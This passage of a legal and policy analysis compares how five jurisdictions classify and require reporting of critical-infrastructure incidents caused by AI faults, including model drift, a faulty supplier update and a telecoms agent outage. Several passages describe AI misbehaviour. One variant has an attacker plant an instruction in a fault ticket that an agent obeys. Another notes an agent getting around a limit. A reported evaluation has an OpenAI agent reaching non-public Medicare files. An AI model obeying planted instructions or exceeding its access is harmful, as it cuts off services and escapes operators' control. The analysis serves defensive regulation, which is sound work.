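Canada's definition has no "unauthorised" condition. Under the Government of Canada's Act, a cyber security incident includes any "act, omission or circumstance" that interferes with a vital service or vital system, by affecting its continuity or security, or with a critical cyber system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Something that only "may interfere" with them also counts. "Circumstance" fits drift particularly well, since drift may have no starting date, and "may interfere" could include a near miss. Charland observes that this part of the Act seems to have drawn on the Australian Act, which makes the absence of "unauthorised" more striking.

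A company's lawyers could still argue that Parliament's term, *cyber security* incident, implies an attacker, as does the Act's stated purpose of protecting systems "from being compromised". That argument might persuade a court to exclude a fault with only a remote connection to computers. But it seems too weak to justify reading a requirement for an attacker into a definition that lists omissions and circumstances.

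The Canadian telecoms powers, which are already in force, are similarly broad. Charland's summary lists interference, manipulation, disruption and degradation as the threats that orders can address. According to a Commons speech on the bill, reproduced on openparliament.ca, the powers could also deal equally with human error and climate-related disruption. An outage like the one at Rogers would fit that description, and it would be odd to exclude the same mistake because software made it.

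Article 6(6) of NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of the services that network and information systems offer or make accessible. It doesn't matter who, if anyone, caused the event. NIS2 separately defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised these things but did not. It is less clear whether drift counts as an event. The two-hour power cut in the forecast case clearly does, but if an engineer had scheduled an extra power station, there might have been no power cut, only a model that had been getting steadily worse since spring.

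The British wording is changing. Under the 2018 regulations, an incident is an event with an actual adverse effect on the "security" of network and information systems. They define security as the ability to resist any action that compromises the data or the related services. A strict reading excludes the forecast case, because a drifted model leaves the company's computers as resistant to interference as before. A looser reading is also possible, because the UK government takes an all-hazards view of the regime and presumes that equipment failure and human error can affect security.

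The Bill would settle much of this by adding the word "operation". According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, it would extend the definition to events that have, or could have, an adverse effect on the "operation or security" of systems. A detector that stops detecting leaks is operating badly even if it is secure. The department's two examples, ransomware and hackers who gain access and wait, both involve attackers, and a company could cite them as evidence of what ministers had in mind. But the notes are explanatory, Parliament has not endorsed them, and "operation" ordinarily covers much more than hacking. The final text may also differ from the 2025 version. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported in September that the government had broadened the test for reporting incidents by widening the data that companies must consider.

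Britain's telecoms law is already broader than its NIS Regulations. The Telecommunications Security Act defines a "security compromise" to include anything that compromises the availability, performance or functionality of a public network or service, and it lists unauthorised access separately. A mistake by a telecoms operator's AI agent would easily meet this definition. Whether a similar mistake at a grid company would count under the NIS Regulations is doubtful until the Bill takes effect.

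The FCC's outage rules are the main American exception to the attack-based approach. They define an outage as a significant degradation in users' ability to communicate that results from a failure or degradation in the provider's network. The cause could be a storm, a severed cable or an AI agent.

### The three cases in five jurisdictions

The table applies these definitions to the test cases, assuming that the company and the system are in scope. The last column is a variant of the agent case in which an attacker has planted the instruction in a fault ticket. The answers are interpretations, since no court appears to have ruled on a comparable AI fault. Even where the table classes a fault as an incident, it may be too small for the operator to have to report.

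| | Forecast case | Leak case | Agent case | Agent case with a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, once the Act is in force | Yes. The bad forecast interfered with the continuity of supply. | Probably. The update interfered with the integrity of the detector, even though the pipeline kept delivering. | Yes. The route change interrupted a vital service. | Yes, for the same reason. |
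| United Kingdom | Doubtful now, because the fault must affect "security". Probably yes under the Bill, which adds "operation". | Doubtful now. Probably yes under the Bill, because the detector operated badly. | Yes. Telecoms law covers anything that compromises a network's availability. | Yes, for the same reason. |
| European Union | Probably. The shortage cut off a service that depends on the company's systems, and the forecast data was wrong. | Uncertain. The detector stayed on, so the answer depends on what "integrity" means. | Yes. Subscribers lost a service that the network offers. | Yes, for the same reason. |
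| United States | No. There was no malicious act and nobody lacked authority. | Only while the company is investigating a possible cyber incident, under the TSA directives. | Not a cyber incident, because the agent had authority. It is an outage under FCC rules. | Yes. The attacker had no authority to disrupt the network. It is also an FCC outage. |
| Australia | No. Nobody interfered with the model or its data. | Probably not, unless the supplier had no right to install the update. | Probably not. The operator had authorised the agent to change the network. | Yes. The attacker was not entitled to impair the network. |

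The EU's answer in the forecast case is less certain than "probably" may suggest. A grid company could argue that electricity, which reaches customers through wires and transformers, isn't a service that a computer system "offers" or makes "accessible". The regulator would then have to show that the forecast data had lost its integrity. National laws implementing NIS2 might also differ on this point.

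Under Australian law, whether the update in the leak case counts as a cyber security incident depends on the pipeline company's contract with the supplier. If the contract required the company to approve every update and the supplier installed this one without asking, the modification would be unauthorised and the company would have an incident. If the company had accepted the supplier's standard terms, which let the supplier update the product at any time, the same update would be authorised and there would be no incident. It is strange that the more careful company has more to report, although a regulator might not mind, since that company is also more likely to notice the problem.

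In the agent case, a planted instruction changes whether the outage counts as a cyber incident, but only in the United States and Australia. The agent issues the same command and the same 2 million subscribers are affected either way. An operator can apply an effect-based definition as soon as the phones stop working, but to apply an attack-based one it has to find out why the agent issued the command. The evidence may be one sentence in one of several thousand tickets, and if the company doesn't keep a record of the text its agent reads, it may never know. The agencies advise operators to log AI decisions under a distinct identity, which would at least separate the agent's commands from an engineer's.

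The difference in cause can also be slight. A technician might paste old instructions into a ticket, and the agent might follow them just as it would follow an attacker's. Because the technician was authorized to write in the ticket and meant no harm, the event would probably fall outside the American and Australian cyber definitions. But an attacker could exploit the same weakness next, so a cyber agency would surely want to know about it.

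### Whether "integrity" and "availability" already cover a malfunction

Some lawyers might argue that these distinctions are exaggerated. Almost every definition refers to the integrity and availability of systems or data, and a model that gives wrong answers has arguably lost its integrity. If so, the laws already cover malfunction and governments do not need to change them.

Technical usage supports this view. The international information security vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 27000, defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, and an inaccurate forecast does not meet the first part of that definition. The nine agencies define security in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and they list reduced system availability among the effects of two ordinary AI faults, drift and poor data.

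American federal information security law supports the opposite reading, because it defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. In the forecast case, the model's figure of 30,000 megawatts was wrong, but nobody modified or destroyed it before it reached the control room. "Availability" is similarly ambiguous in the leak case, where the detector was switched on and connected but useless for its purpose.

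The broad view also needs a limit. Every forecast is wrong by some amount, so if any inaccuracy is a loss of integrity, a grid company would have an incident every day. Canada's "may interfere" makes this worse, since even an error of 50 megawatts could conceivably interfere with something. A workable limit would be the range of error the operator set when it put the model into service. If the company accepted errors of up to 2%, or 600 megawatts on a forecast of 30,000, an error of 1,200 megawatts would count as a loss of integrity. Engineers could test for this, but the limit works only if the operator has set a range, and an operator could set one so wide that very few errors would count.

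Even if a court accepted the broad view of "integrity", little would change in the United States or Australia, because their definitions would still require a lack of authority. When a forecast loses its integrity through drift, no one has acted without authority, so the fault falls outside those definitions. Covering it would take an amendment or a separate rule such as the FCC's.

The attack-based approach is defensible because a national cyber agency exists largely to catch intruders and warn their next victims, and it can do little with a report that a forecasting model needs retraining. If the agency also received reports of every software error, its analysts might overlook intrusions. Energy and telecoms regulators may still learn of some faults that are not cyber incidents, because they often receive outage reports through other channels.

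This defence is good for faults that affect one company and have an obvious cause, but much weaker for faults in a shared model. Suppose the same update has made leak detectors less sensitive at eight pipeline companies. Once one company finds the fault, the other seven need a warning as urgently as if a hacker had caused it, and the cyber agency may be the only body in contact with all of them. An outage regulator wouldn't help, because the fault may not have stopped any of the pipelines. It is probably better to define incidents by their effects, and limit how many qualify by the size of the harm, than to make the operator establish the cause first.

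### Risks that never become incidents

The duty to manage risks can cover faults that the definition of an incident leaves out, most clearly in Australia. There, a responsible entity with a risk management programme must identify hazards that pose a material risk to the asset, including to its availability, integrity and reliability, and must minimise or eliminate those risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The duty covers supply-chain and natural hazards as well as cyber ones, and it applies even when there is no attacker. A grid company that knew its forecasting model was drifting and did nothing could therefore breach this duty, even though the resulting power cut would not be a cyber security incident.

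The EU and British risk duties are also wide. NIS2 requires measures based on an all-hazards approach, and its recitals mention system failures and human error alongside malicious acts. The UK government applies the British duty to any risk related to the functioning of the systems the service depends on. Both duties could cover drift, a bad update or an agent with excessive permissions well before any of them caused an outage. A British regulator unsure whether the forecast case is an incident under the 2018 wording might find it easier to argue that the company managed the risk badly.

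In the United States, the gap between the two duties is smaller. NERC's CIP standards require controls on access, changes and suppliers. Some of these controls would constrain an AI system that is in scope, but the standards are meant to prevent compromise rather than inaccuracy. The TSA directives likewise aim to keep intruders out of pipeline systems and limit the damage if they get in. NERC's other standards, on operating the grid, cover next-day planning, which a bad forecast affects. But they are reliability rules rather than cybersecurity rules, so a regulator using them would be acting outside the designated-operator regime.

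Canada's Act defines an incident broadly, but it is less clear whether an operator's security programme must cover drift. The programme must address "organizational cyber security risks", and the Act doesn't define a cyber security risk, so an operator could claim that drift is an engineering quality problem and leave it out. However, the operator must also take steps to detect cyber security incidents, which include circumstances that may interfere with a vital service. It would make little sense to require a company to detect such a circumstance but not to manage the risk of it.

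The cabinet could remove the doubt by regulation before any operator tests it, without another vote in Parliament. The programme's required steps are subject to regulations, and the Act lets the cabinet prescribe additional steps. A regulation could state that the risks include loss of accuracy in an automated system, changes a supplier makes to a model, and actions an agent takes outside its assigned task.

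## Setting duties before and during AI use

Operators must already have a security programme, so regulators can use it to require AI controls without waiting for an incident or a new statute. Nine controls would address most of the failures in the three test cases: an inventory of models, a justification for using each one, testing before deployment, limits on what the AI may change, human override, a fallback, control of updates, monitoring for drift, and logs. Existing law supports some of these controls much better than others.

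### What the law already requires

In the EU, Article 21 of NIS2 requires "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and lists ten subjects they must cover. These include risk analysis, business continuity, supply-chain security, the purchase and maintenance of systems, access control and asset management. The list binds operators through national law. It doesn't mention AI, but it applies to a model on a covered system as to any other software.

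NERC's standards are also binding, within their narrow scope. The most relevant is CIP-010, which covers configuration changes. Under version 4, a grid company must record which software and versions run on its high- and medium-impact systems, authorise any departure from that record, and check that the change hasn't weakened its security controls.

Britain sets a general duty, and regulators add detail through guidance. The National Cyber Security Centre publishes the Cyber Assessment Framework, a set of outcomes such as knowing which assets a service depends on. Its August 2025 version covers AI risks more fully. Ofgem uses the framework to assess energy companies, although it is not itself law. The NIS Regulations require operators to "have regard to" relevant guidance from their regulator. In May 2025, Ofgem published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector, covering governance,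 risk and staff competence. This guidance creates no new duties, and at most an energy company has to consider it and have a good reason for not following it.

The table shows the closest rule for each control. The matches are interpretations, because none of these texts uses the nine headings.

| Control | NIS2 Article 21 (binding) | NERC CIP standards (binding for systems in scope) | UK Cyber Assessment Framework (guidance under a binding duty) |
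|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Asset management | Identification of higher-impact systems and their software | Asset management |
| Case for use | Risk analysis, but no need to justify choosing AI | None | Risk management |
| Testing before deployment | Security when buying or developing systems | Tests of security controls, not accuracy | Assurance that security measures work |
| Limits on what the AI may change | Access control | Access control | Identity and access control |
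| Human override | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Fallback | Business continuity | Recovery plans | Resilience and recovery planning |
| Control of updates | Maintenance and supply-chain security | Change control under CIP-010 | System security and supply chain |
| Monitoring for drift | Not named | None | Security monitoring, which need not measure accuracy |
| Logs | Implied by incident handling | Security events such as log-ins | Security monitoring |

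Australia's duty to minimise material risks is already in force and is broad enough to support all nine. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, notes that a programme must also comply with one of several listed cyber frameworks. Before the latest changes, the firm thought the government might add an AI framework to the list or put AI duties into the law some other way.

The government has now taken the second course. *Australia critical infrastructure rules tighten risk* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the Enhanced Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program Rules extend operators' duties to AI and emerging technology, obsolete systems and insider threats. The first obligations, which include additional material risks, patching and initial personnel measures, take effect in mid-2027. Stronger cyber frameworks and better log-in security follow in mid-2028, as do the supply-chain measures,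 which matter most in the leak case. Jeremy O'Donohue of the IT company Kinetic IT told Tarre that operators who treat the two dates as one deadline would have to do two years' work in months.

Canada's programme duty is not yet in force. Once it is, it could accommodate any of the nine controls, but an operator would have to work out the details unless regulations specified them.

### How voluntary guidance becomes enforceable

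The nine agencies' guidance of December 2025 is much more specific about AI than any of these rules. It has four principles. The first, "Understand AI", covers the technology's risks, secure development and staff training. Under the second, operators consider whether to use AI in operational technology and what they need from their data and vendors. The third covers governance, including who is responsible for a model and how the company tests it. The fourth covers oversight once the model is running, including human intervention, logs and safe ways to fail.

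CISA and the other agencies state that their guidance is entirely voluntary. It can still matter in an enforcement case, because words like "appropriate" need some outside standard. Suppose a British grid company sets no limits for drift and its model fails. The company could argue that it managed the risk in another way, but it would struggle to argue that drift was an obscure problem, since Britain's cyber agency had helped write the advice on detecting it. The regulator would be enforcing the binding duty and using the guidance as evidence of what that duty required. NIS2 allows a similar argument, because it requires operators to take account of the state of the art and relevant standards.

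Under Britain's Telecommunications Security Act, ministers can issue a code of practice for telecoms companies. A company doesn't break the law merely by departing from the code, but Ofcom and the courts must take it into account where it is relevant, and Ofcom can require the company to explain a departure. Ministers could use the code to set out what they expect of AI agents without fixing every detail in legislation.

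Guidance has limits as a legal standard. The agencies note that current AI standards mostly suit office IT rather than operational technology, so there may be little settled practice for a regulator to cite. Their advice to "limit active control" by AI without a person involved doesn't specify how much control is acceptable. If a regulator intends to judge operators by the document, it would be fairer to adopt the relevant parts in advance and set an effective date.

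In August, *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* (Orton, 2026) discussed how a new White House executive order on AI could change security standards and funding for essential services. An executive order instructs federal agencies, which can bind private companies only under powers that Congress has given them. For example, the TSA could add AI controls to its pipeline directives, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission could tell NERC to write a standard. Until an agency acts, a grid or pipeline company's legal duties stay the same.

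### Finding out which models are in use

A company needs an inventory of its AI before it can apply the other controls consistently. Compiling one is difficult because suppliers add AI to products the company already owns. EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026) plausibly claims that most utilities run more AI than their leaders realise, often with no one person accountable for it. An ordinary asset register might list the leak detector's server and software without showing that the software contains a learned model.

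On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened Case 26-M-0552 with an order to 12 named electric, gas and water utilities. They include Con Edison, National Grid, New York State Electric & Gas and Central Hudson, according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*, which quotes the order. The utilities had 60 days, until 16 November, to make two filings, unless the commission's secretary granted an extension.

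One filing is an inventory of every AI use case in the utility's operations. For each, the utility must describe the system, its purpose and the level of human oversight. The other filing describes the utility's policies, including how it verifies results, tests systems before deployment, lets staff override them and protects personal data. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) reports that utilities must also identify the type of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. National Grid told the outlet it would provide the inventory and cited its existing safeguards for customer data.

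The order defines AI as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, so it covers old forecasting models as well as new chatbots. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission is concerned about hallucinations, misconfiguration and "functional brittleness" as well as cyberattacks. The commission plans to judge the utilities' procedures against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks", but it has not required any particular framework. This gives voluntary standards some practical force, although a utility can't be sure which ones the commission will use.

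The commission is acting under utility law, which requires safe and reliable service, rather than under a cybersecurity law for designated operators, so it doesn't need to show that an AI fault involved an attacker. It can also ask about local distribution networks, which NERC's standards exclude. But the order covers only one state and no telecoms companies, and it requires disclosure without setting a minimum level of control.

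A disclosure in another proceeding shows that a short answer can be useful. *NYSEG, RG&E disclose $9,160 in CALL IQ AI charges* (2026) describes how New York State Electric & Gas and Rochester Gas and Electric answered questions from Alexander Phoenix, an individual taking part in their rate cases. Their system analyses customer calls handled by in-house staff and cannot change bills or accounts. A regulator probably learns more about the risk from that last fact than it would from the model's name. For a network agent, the equivalent answer would list the settings its credentials allow it to change.

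An accurate answer can be out of date within weeks. Dennis DiBari, who presented the order for the commission's staff, called the inventory "step zero" and said he would propose updates as new uses emerge. The commission's chair, Rory Christian, spoke of reports every six months, which The News International presented as a requirement. Ampyx Cyber found that the order's text requires only the two November filings. Unless that changes, a utility could report an advisory tool in November, give it control of equipment in January, and not have to file again under the order.

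Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy with an interest in selling compliance work, supports its case for continuous updates with an incident from Australia. In an internal evaluation on 18 June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicines, and the agent got into files on a Medicare statistics portal that were not open to the public. OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend, and it learned of this only on 11 August. OpenAI was running both the agent and the evaluation, whereas a utility that rents an agent would normally see less of what the agent does. An inventory therefore can't replace monitoring, however often the utility updates it.

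Arizona began earlier but asked less of utilities. The Arizona Corporation Commission's notice, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026), describes a docket she opened on 24 March to explore how AI could help deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably. She "requests" information from electricity, gas and larger water companies about uses such as forecasting, storm response and buying equipment. EEPower wrote that the commission was "directing" utilities to respond, but the notice does not support that word.

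Arizona Public Service filed a response in April. The commission scheduled a workshop for 21 October with the Electric Power Research Institute, four utilities and its own staff. A voluntary inquiry may produce franker discussion of what works, but companies with the weakest controls have little reason to disclose those weaknesses. New York's order is a better basis for supervision because every named utility must answer.

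### Deciding to use a model and testing it

None of the regimes clearly requires an operator to show that AI is better than a simpler tool. Under NIS2, an operator's risk analysis must address the dangers of a model it has chosen, but the operator can choose AI because a competitor has it. The nine agencies recommend that operators first ask whether an established technology would do the job.

Their fictional generator project shows what a written case might contain. The company wants to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. False alarms must be rare enough that staff still act on alerts, and data collection must use no more than 80% of network bandwidth. A regulator could ask an operator for a page like this without judging whether the purchase makes commercial sense. The operator could also compare the model's performance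 with these targets a year later.

The agencies advise testing AI first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems outside production, and only then in the live plant. Existing legal rules mostly address a narrower problem. CIP-010 requires a grid company to test most changes to high-impact systems before putting them into production, but the tests check whether security controls still work. A new forecasting model could pass because its passwords, ports and patches were in order, even if its forecast was off by 1,200 megawatts.

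An accuracy test needs enough difficult cases. Suppose a new version of the leak detector misses one leak in five, and the pipeline company tests it on recordings of ten past leaks. The faulty version would still have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of catching all ten. With 30 recordings, the chance of catching them all falls to about 0.1%. But a company with two leaks a year would need 15 years to collect 30 recordings, so a useful test may need simulated leaks or records shared by several companies. A regulator that asks only whether the operator "tested" the model would not learn whether the test used enough cases.

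### Limits, override and fallback

NIS2 and NERC's standards both require access control, and this requirement is regulators' best existing means of limiting an AI agent. Access controls usually determine who may enter a system, but a company using an agent also needs to decide how much the agent may change once inside.

In the agent case, the telecoms operator could have made the network block any change that would affect more than 10,000 subscribers unless an engineer approved it. This limit should be in the network's own software, because the agent might misread a limit written only in its instructions, or an attacker might override it. The operator could also have made changes in stages. If the agent had first moved traffic for 1% of the 2 million subscribers, and engineers had reversed the change after ten minutes, the loss would have been about 3,300 subscriber-hours instead of 8 million.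 Some routing changes can't be split up this way and would need approval beforehand.

EEPower would go further and require human authority over every action that changes the state of the grid, either through a person's decision or through a protocol that people had approved. The second option is necessary because some local controllers have to act faster than a person can. But it would also let a company approve a protocol so broad that the agent could do nearly anything.

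Even individual approval can become a formality. If an agent proposes 400 changes in an eight-hour shift and one engineer reviews them all, the engineer has 72 seconds for each. The agencies suggest placing the points of intervention where a reading passes a safety threshold or equipment changes state, which would give the engineer fewer and more important decisions. No designated-operator law in the comparison explicitly requires human override, although a regulator could treat it as part of an appropriate security programme. The EU AI Act has separate rules on human oversight.

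The law is stronger on fallback. NIS2 requires business continuity measures, and NERC requires recovery plans for higher-impact systems. But recovery usually means restoring the same system, which doesn't help if the restored model is as wrong as before. The agencies advise operators to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control. To check that staff can still manage without the model, a regulator could ask the operator to switch it off for a day twice a year, preferably in mild weather, and record what happens.

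### Updates, drift and logs

Under CIP-010, a company would detect an unauthorised change to a model on a covered grid system if its record of installed software included the model's version. Suppliers can make that version hard to track by changing the model's learned values without changing the package number the company records, such as "forecasting package 6.2". EEPower recommends logging every retraining and update the way engineers already log changes to protection relays, the devices that disconnect faulty equipment. This probably wouldn't require a new legal concept.

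For pipelines and telecoms outside the United States, the broader duties on maintenance and suppliers have to serve the same purpose. It is unclear whether Canada's duty to notify the regulator of material changes in third-party products would cover a routine model update. Reporting every update would overwhelm the regulator, but a change that makes a pipeline's only leak detector less sensitive should count as material.

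The agencies also want vendors to tell customers when they find signs that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This would include faults like the leak detector's, which ordinary vulnerability reports do not cover. The agencies advise operators to negotiate for the power to switch AI features off. Both terms depend on the vendor's agreement unless a regulator requires them in the operator's programme.

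Drift monitoring has the weakest legal support of the controls on a running model. A company can monitor its systems continuously for intruders without comparing a demand forecast with actual use. American utility finance may further discourage drift monitoring. EEPower notes that ratemaking rewards capital investment, whereas retraining and monitoring are recurring costs. A utility might therefore earn a return on buying a model but not on paying staff to monitor it. The same incentive favours on-premises systems over cloud services, which could have the benefit of keeping more models inside NERC's protected perimeters.

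Logs have a firmer legal basis, but the rules may require the wrong records. NERC's standards require logs of events such as successful and failed log-ins. In the agent case, comparable logs would show that the agent's account had entered the system properly, but not the fault ticket it had read or why it chose a route. The agencies recommend recording timestamps, inputs and outputs. One unnamed expert quoted in Utility Dive's *Google supersizes PJM VPP* (2026) thought most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. New York's filings could give regulators a way to check that opinion.

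### Which control catches the forecast error

Regularly comparing forecasts with actual demand is the control that fits the forecast case. The agencies suggest a similar technique, statistical process control, for spotting odd results from a maintenance model. Testing before deployment would probably not have prevented the forecast failure, because the model was accurate when the developer built it. Change control wouldn't have helped either, since nobody changed the model.

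Suppose that when the model works properly, its daily errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 300 megawatts, or 1% of a 30,000-megawatt peak. Consumption then changes, and each week the model's forecasts fall another 25 megawatts below actual demand. By week 40 the average shortfall is 1,000 megawatts. Random daily variation adds another 200 megawatts one day, which produces the company's 1,200-megawatt error.

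Averaging the errors over seven days makes the drift much easier to see. If the daily errors are independent, the standard deviation of the weekly average is 300/√7, or about 113 megawatts. A common rule is to investigate when an average moves more than three standard deviations from normal, here 340 megawatts. The drift reaches 350 megawatts in week 14, about 26 weeks before the power cut.

Real forecast errors are not independent, because a model that is wrong about a cold Monday will often be wrong about Tuesday too, so the company would need a wider limit to avoid constant false alarms. But even if it doubled the limit to 680 megawatts, the drift would pass it in week 28, leaving 12 weeks to retrain the model or switch to a simpler forecast based on similar recent days. Many grid operators already track forecast errors. The legal question is whether a regulator can require this tracking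 and require someone to act when the errors grow.

Australia comes closest to requiring this check today, because comparing two columns of numbers each week is clearly a reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk. The 2026 rules should make it harder to argue that AI is outside the programme. A regulator in the EU or Britain could require the same check under the duty to take appropriate measures, but would first have to persuade the company or a court that accuracy is part of security.

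Canada's Act could support the requirement once it is in force, especially if a regulation names loss of accuracy. In the United States, NERC's cybersecurity standards would not require the comparison even if they covered the forecasting model. TOP-002, a NERC operating standard, requires a next-day plan that addresses demand patterns and reserves, but it doesn't require the company to measure how far its model has drifted. New York's order probably wouldn't cover this case either, because the state's independent system operator, not the local utilities, schedules the power stations.

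## Reporting AI failures to the authorities

Even a good security programme will let some faults through, and regulators usually depend on the operator to report them. Reporting duties cover fewer events than the legal definitions of an incident, because most apply only above a threshold of seriousness. Most deadlines run from when the operator knew or believed that an incident had happened.

### What each regime requires

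The table covers the cyber regimes and the two telecoms laws that treat an outage as reportable whatever its cause.

| | Trigger | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (not in force) | Incident affecting a critical cyber system | None in the Act | Set by regulation, at most 72 hours | Communications Security Establishment, the national cyber agency, then the regulator | Left to regulations |
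| UK, NIS Regulations | Incident affecting the security of systems | Significant impact on the service, judged by users, duration and area | 72 hours from awareness | Sector regulator | Service affected, timing, nature and impact |
| UK, the Bill | Incident affecting the operation or security of systems | Significant impact, actual or likely | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 hours for a full one | Sector regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre | Brief facts first, then a fuller account |
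| UK, telecoms | Security compromise, including loss of availability | Significant effect on the network or service | As soon as reasonably practicable | Ofcom | Set out in Ofcom's guidance |
| EU, NIS2 | Incident, whatever its cause | Severe disruption or loss, or considerable damage to others, actual or possible | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report a month later | National response team or authority | Whether the company suspects a malicious act, then severity, then root cause |
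| US, NERC | Malicious act or suspicious event | Compromise or disruption of a system in scope, or an attempt | One hour from the company's determination, or the end of the next day for attempts | The grid industry's information-sharing centre and CISA | Functional impact, attack vector, level of intrusion |
| US, TSA | Cybersecurity incident, including one under investigation | Little beyond the definition | 24 hours from identification | CISA | Systems affected, impact and response |
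| US, FCC | Network outage | 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes | 120 minutes, 72 hours, then a final report within 30 days | FCC | Cause, duration, services and users affected |
| US, CIRCIA (proposed) | Cyber incident without lawful authority | "Substantial" effects | 72 hours from reasonable belief, or 24 hours from a ransom payment | CISA | Systems, dates, impact, methods used and response |
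| Australia | Unauthorised access, modification or impairment | A significant impact on availability shortens the deadline | 12 hours, or 72 hours for lesser impacts | Australian Signals Directorate | Nature and impact of the incident |

NIS2's reporting rules suit AI faults best. A company has to report an incident even if it doesn't suspect malice, and it has a month after its 72-hour notification to work out the cause. NERC's three required items are designed for intrusions, so a grid company whose AI model has drifted would struggle to name an attack vector.

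Other laws require companies to report some incidents caused by AI faults. In the United States, the company in the forecast case would have to send a disturbance report to the Department of Energy within six hours, because more than 50,000 customers lost power for at least an hour. A pipeline company must report a large enough spill to the National Response Center within an hour of confirming it. But the companies would be reporting a power cut or a spill, and officials might never learn that a model was involved.

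### CIRCIA and its unfinished rule

CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) would give a company 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident, starting when the company "reasonably believes" that the incident has occurred. A company that pays a ransom would have 24 hours from the payment to report it, even if the attack was otherwise too small to report. The company would also have to send prompt updates until it tells CISA that it has fully resolved the incident.

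An incident is substantial if it causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, seriously affects the safety of operational systems, or disrupts the company's business. Unauthorised access through a compromised supplier also qualifies. Under the draft, the first three effects count "regardless of cause", but the "without lawful authority" condition still applies, so in practice the phrase covers different kinds of attack and excludes malfunctions.

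The statute gave CISA 18 months from the proposal to finish the rule (Congressional Research Service, *CIRCIA*). CISA missed that deadline and the later targets of May and September 2026. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) lists a Department of Homeland Security shutdown among the reasons for the earlier delays. CISA sent its draft to the White House for review on 1 October, and it was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

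As of early December, companies therefore still appear to have only the 2024 proposal to plan from. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a post by the law firm Wiley, notes that the White House budget office has cleared many final rules within a few weeks, so publication could be close. The text under review is not public. Many commenters on the proposal wanted a narrower scope and less paperwork, and a rule revised that way would be unlikely to cover more AI malfunctions than the proposal does.

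### The agent case hour by hour

Suppose the telecoms operator's agent changes the routes at 10:00 on a Monday. Engineers trace the change to the agent's account by noon and restore service at 14:00, but they don't find out why the agent made the change until 15:00 on Wednesday. The table shows what the company would have to report if it operated in all five jurisdictions and if Canada's Act and the proposed CIRCIA rule were in force. Entries marked "planted" apply only if an attacker put the instruction in a fault ticket.

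| Time | What the operator could know | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:05 | Calls are failing, for reasons unknown | The EU clock starts. In the UK, the company must tell Ofcom as soon as reasonably practicable. |
| Monday 10:30 | The outage has lasted half an hour | The FCC's 120-minute clock starts |
| Monday 12:30 | The agent's account made the change | FCC notice due |
| Tuesday 10:05 | Service is back, but the agent's reason is unclear | EU early warning due |
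| Wednesday 15:00 | Why the agent acted | Ordinary case: no Australian or CIRCIA report. Planted: both clocks start. |
| Thursday 03:00 | The same | Planted: Australian report due |
| Thursday 10:05 to 10:30 | Probably the full sequence of events | EU notification and FCC initial report due. Canadian report due by about now at the latest. |
| Saturday 15:00 | The same | Planted: CIRCIA report due |

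With 2 million users cut off, the outage passes 900,000 user-minutes in 27 seconds, so whether the company must report it to the FCC depends on the 30-minute condition. The company notifies the FCC while the phones are still down. The EU's early warning comes later but is harder to write, because the company must state whether it suspects a malicious act, and on Tuesday morning it can't honestly say.

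In the planted version, Australia's 12-hour limit would expire 65 hours after the outage began, and the CIRCIA deadline after 125 hours, because the company didn't know until Wednesday that anyone had acted without authority. If the company hadn't kept the tickets that its agent read, neither reporting period might ever have started. But "reasonably believes" requires less than proof, so a cautious lawyer might advise filing on Monday evening, once it was clear that the agent had done something nobody could explain.

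In the ordinary version, the company does not have to file a cyber report in Australia or the United States, but it would still have to report the outage. Australia has a separate industry standard on major telecoms outages. In 2023, after the Rogers failure, Canada's telecoms regulator began requiring notice of major outages within two hours. A telecoms operator that cuts off 2 million people will therefore have to notify someone in all five jurisdictions. Smaller faults can go unreported.

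### Faults too small to report

Suppose the agent makes the same mistake on a quieter part of the network and cuts off 20,000 subscribers for 40 minutes. That is 800,000 user-minutes, just under the FCC's threshold. If agents from the same supplier do this at eight companies, the total is 6.4 million user-minutes, but none of the eight has to report an outage.

Reporting thresholds based on the number of users affected and the hours of disruption are reasonable for a cut cable, because the harm is mostly the outage itself. But a new kind of AI fault can be important even if it affects hardly anyone the first time. If an agent has found a way around a limit that engineers thought was firm, other operators using that agent need to know, however few people the first failure affected.

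The authorities have even more trouble learning about near misses. NIS2 lets companies report them voluntarily, and CIRCIA leaves them out. Canada's Act may go furthest, since its definition of an incident can include near misses and the Act sets no minimum size for incidents. Read literally, it would require a grid company to report a bad forecast that a shift engineer caught in time. The cabinet will probably have to narrow the duty by regulation, or the national cyber agency could receive reports of trivial errors from every operator in the country.

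The British government is undecided. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how the Bill could help people identify and report near misses and make sure that operators share lessons from AI incidents. He said they would consult the operators who would have to report. Judging by press coverage of the AI amendment tabled a week later, the ministers' aim is more promising than the amendment's, because a near-miss duty could cover a company's own model as well as an attacker's.

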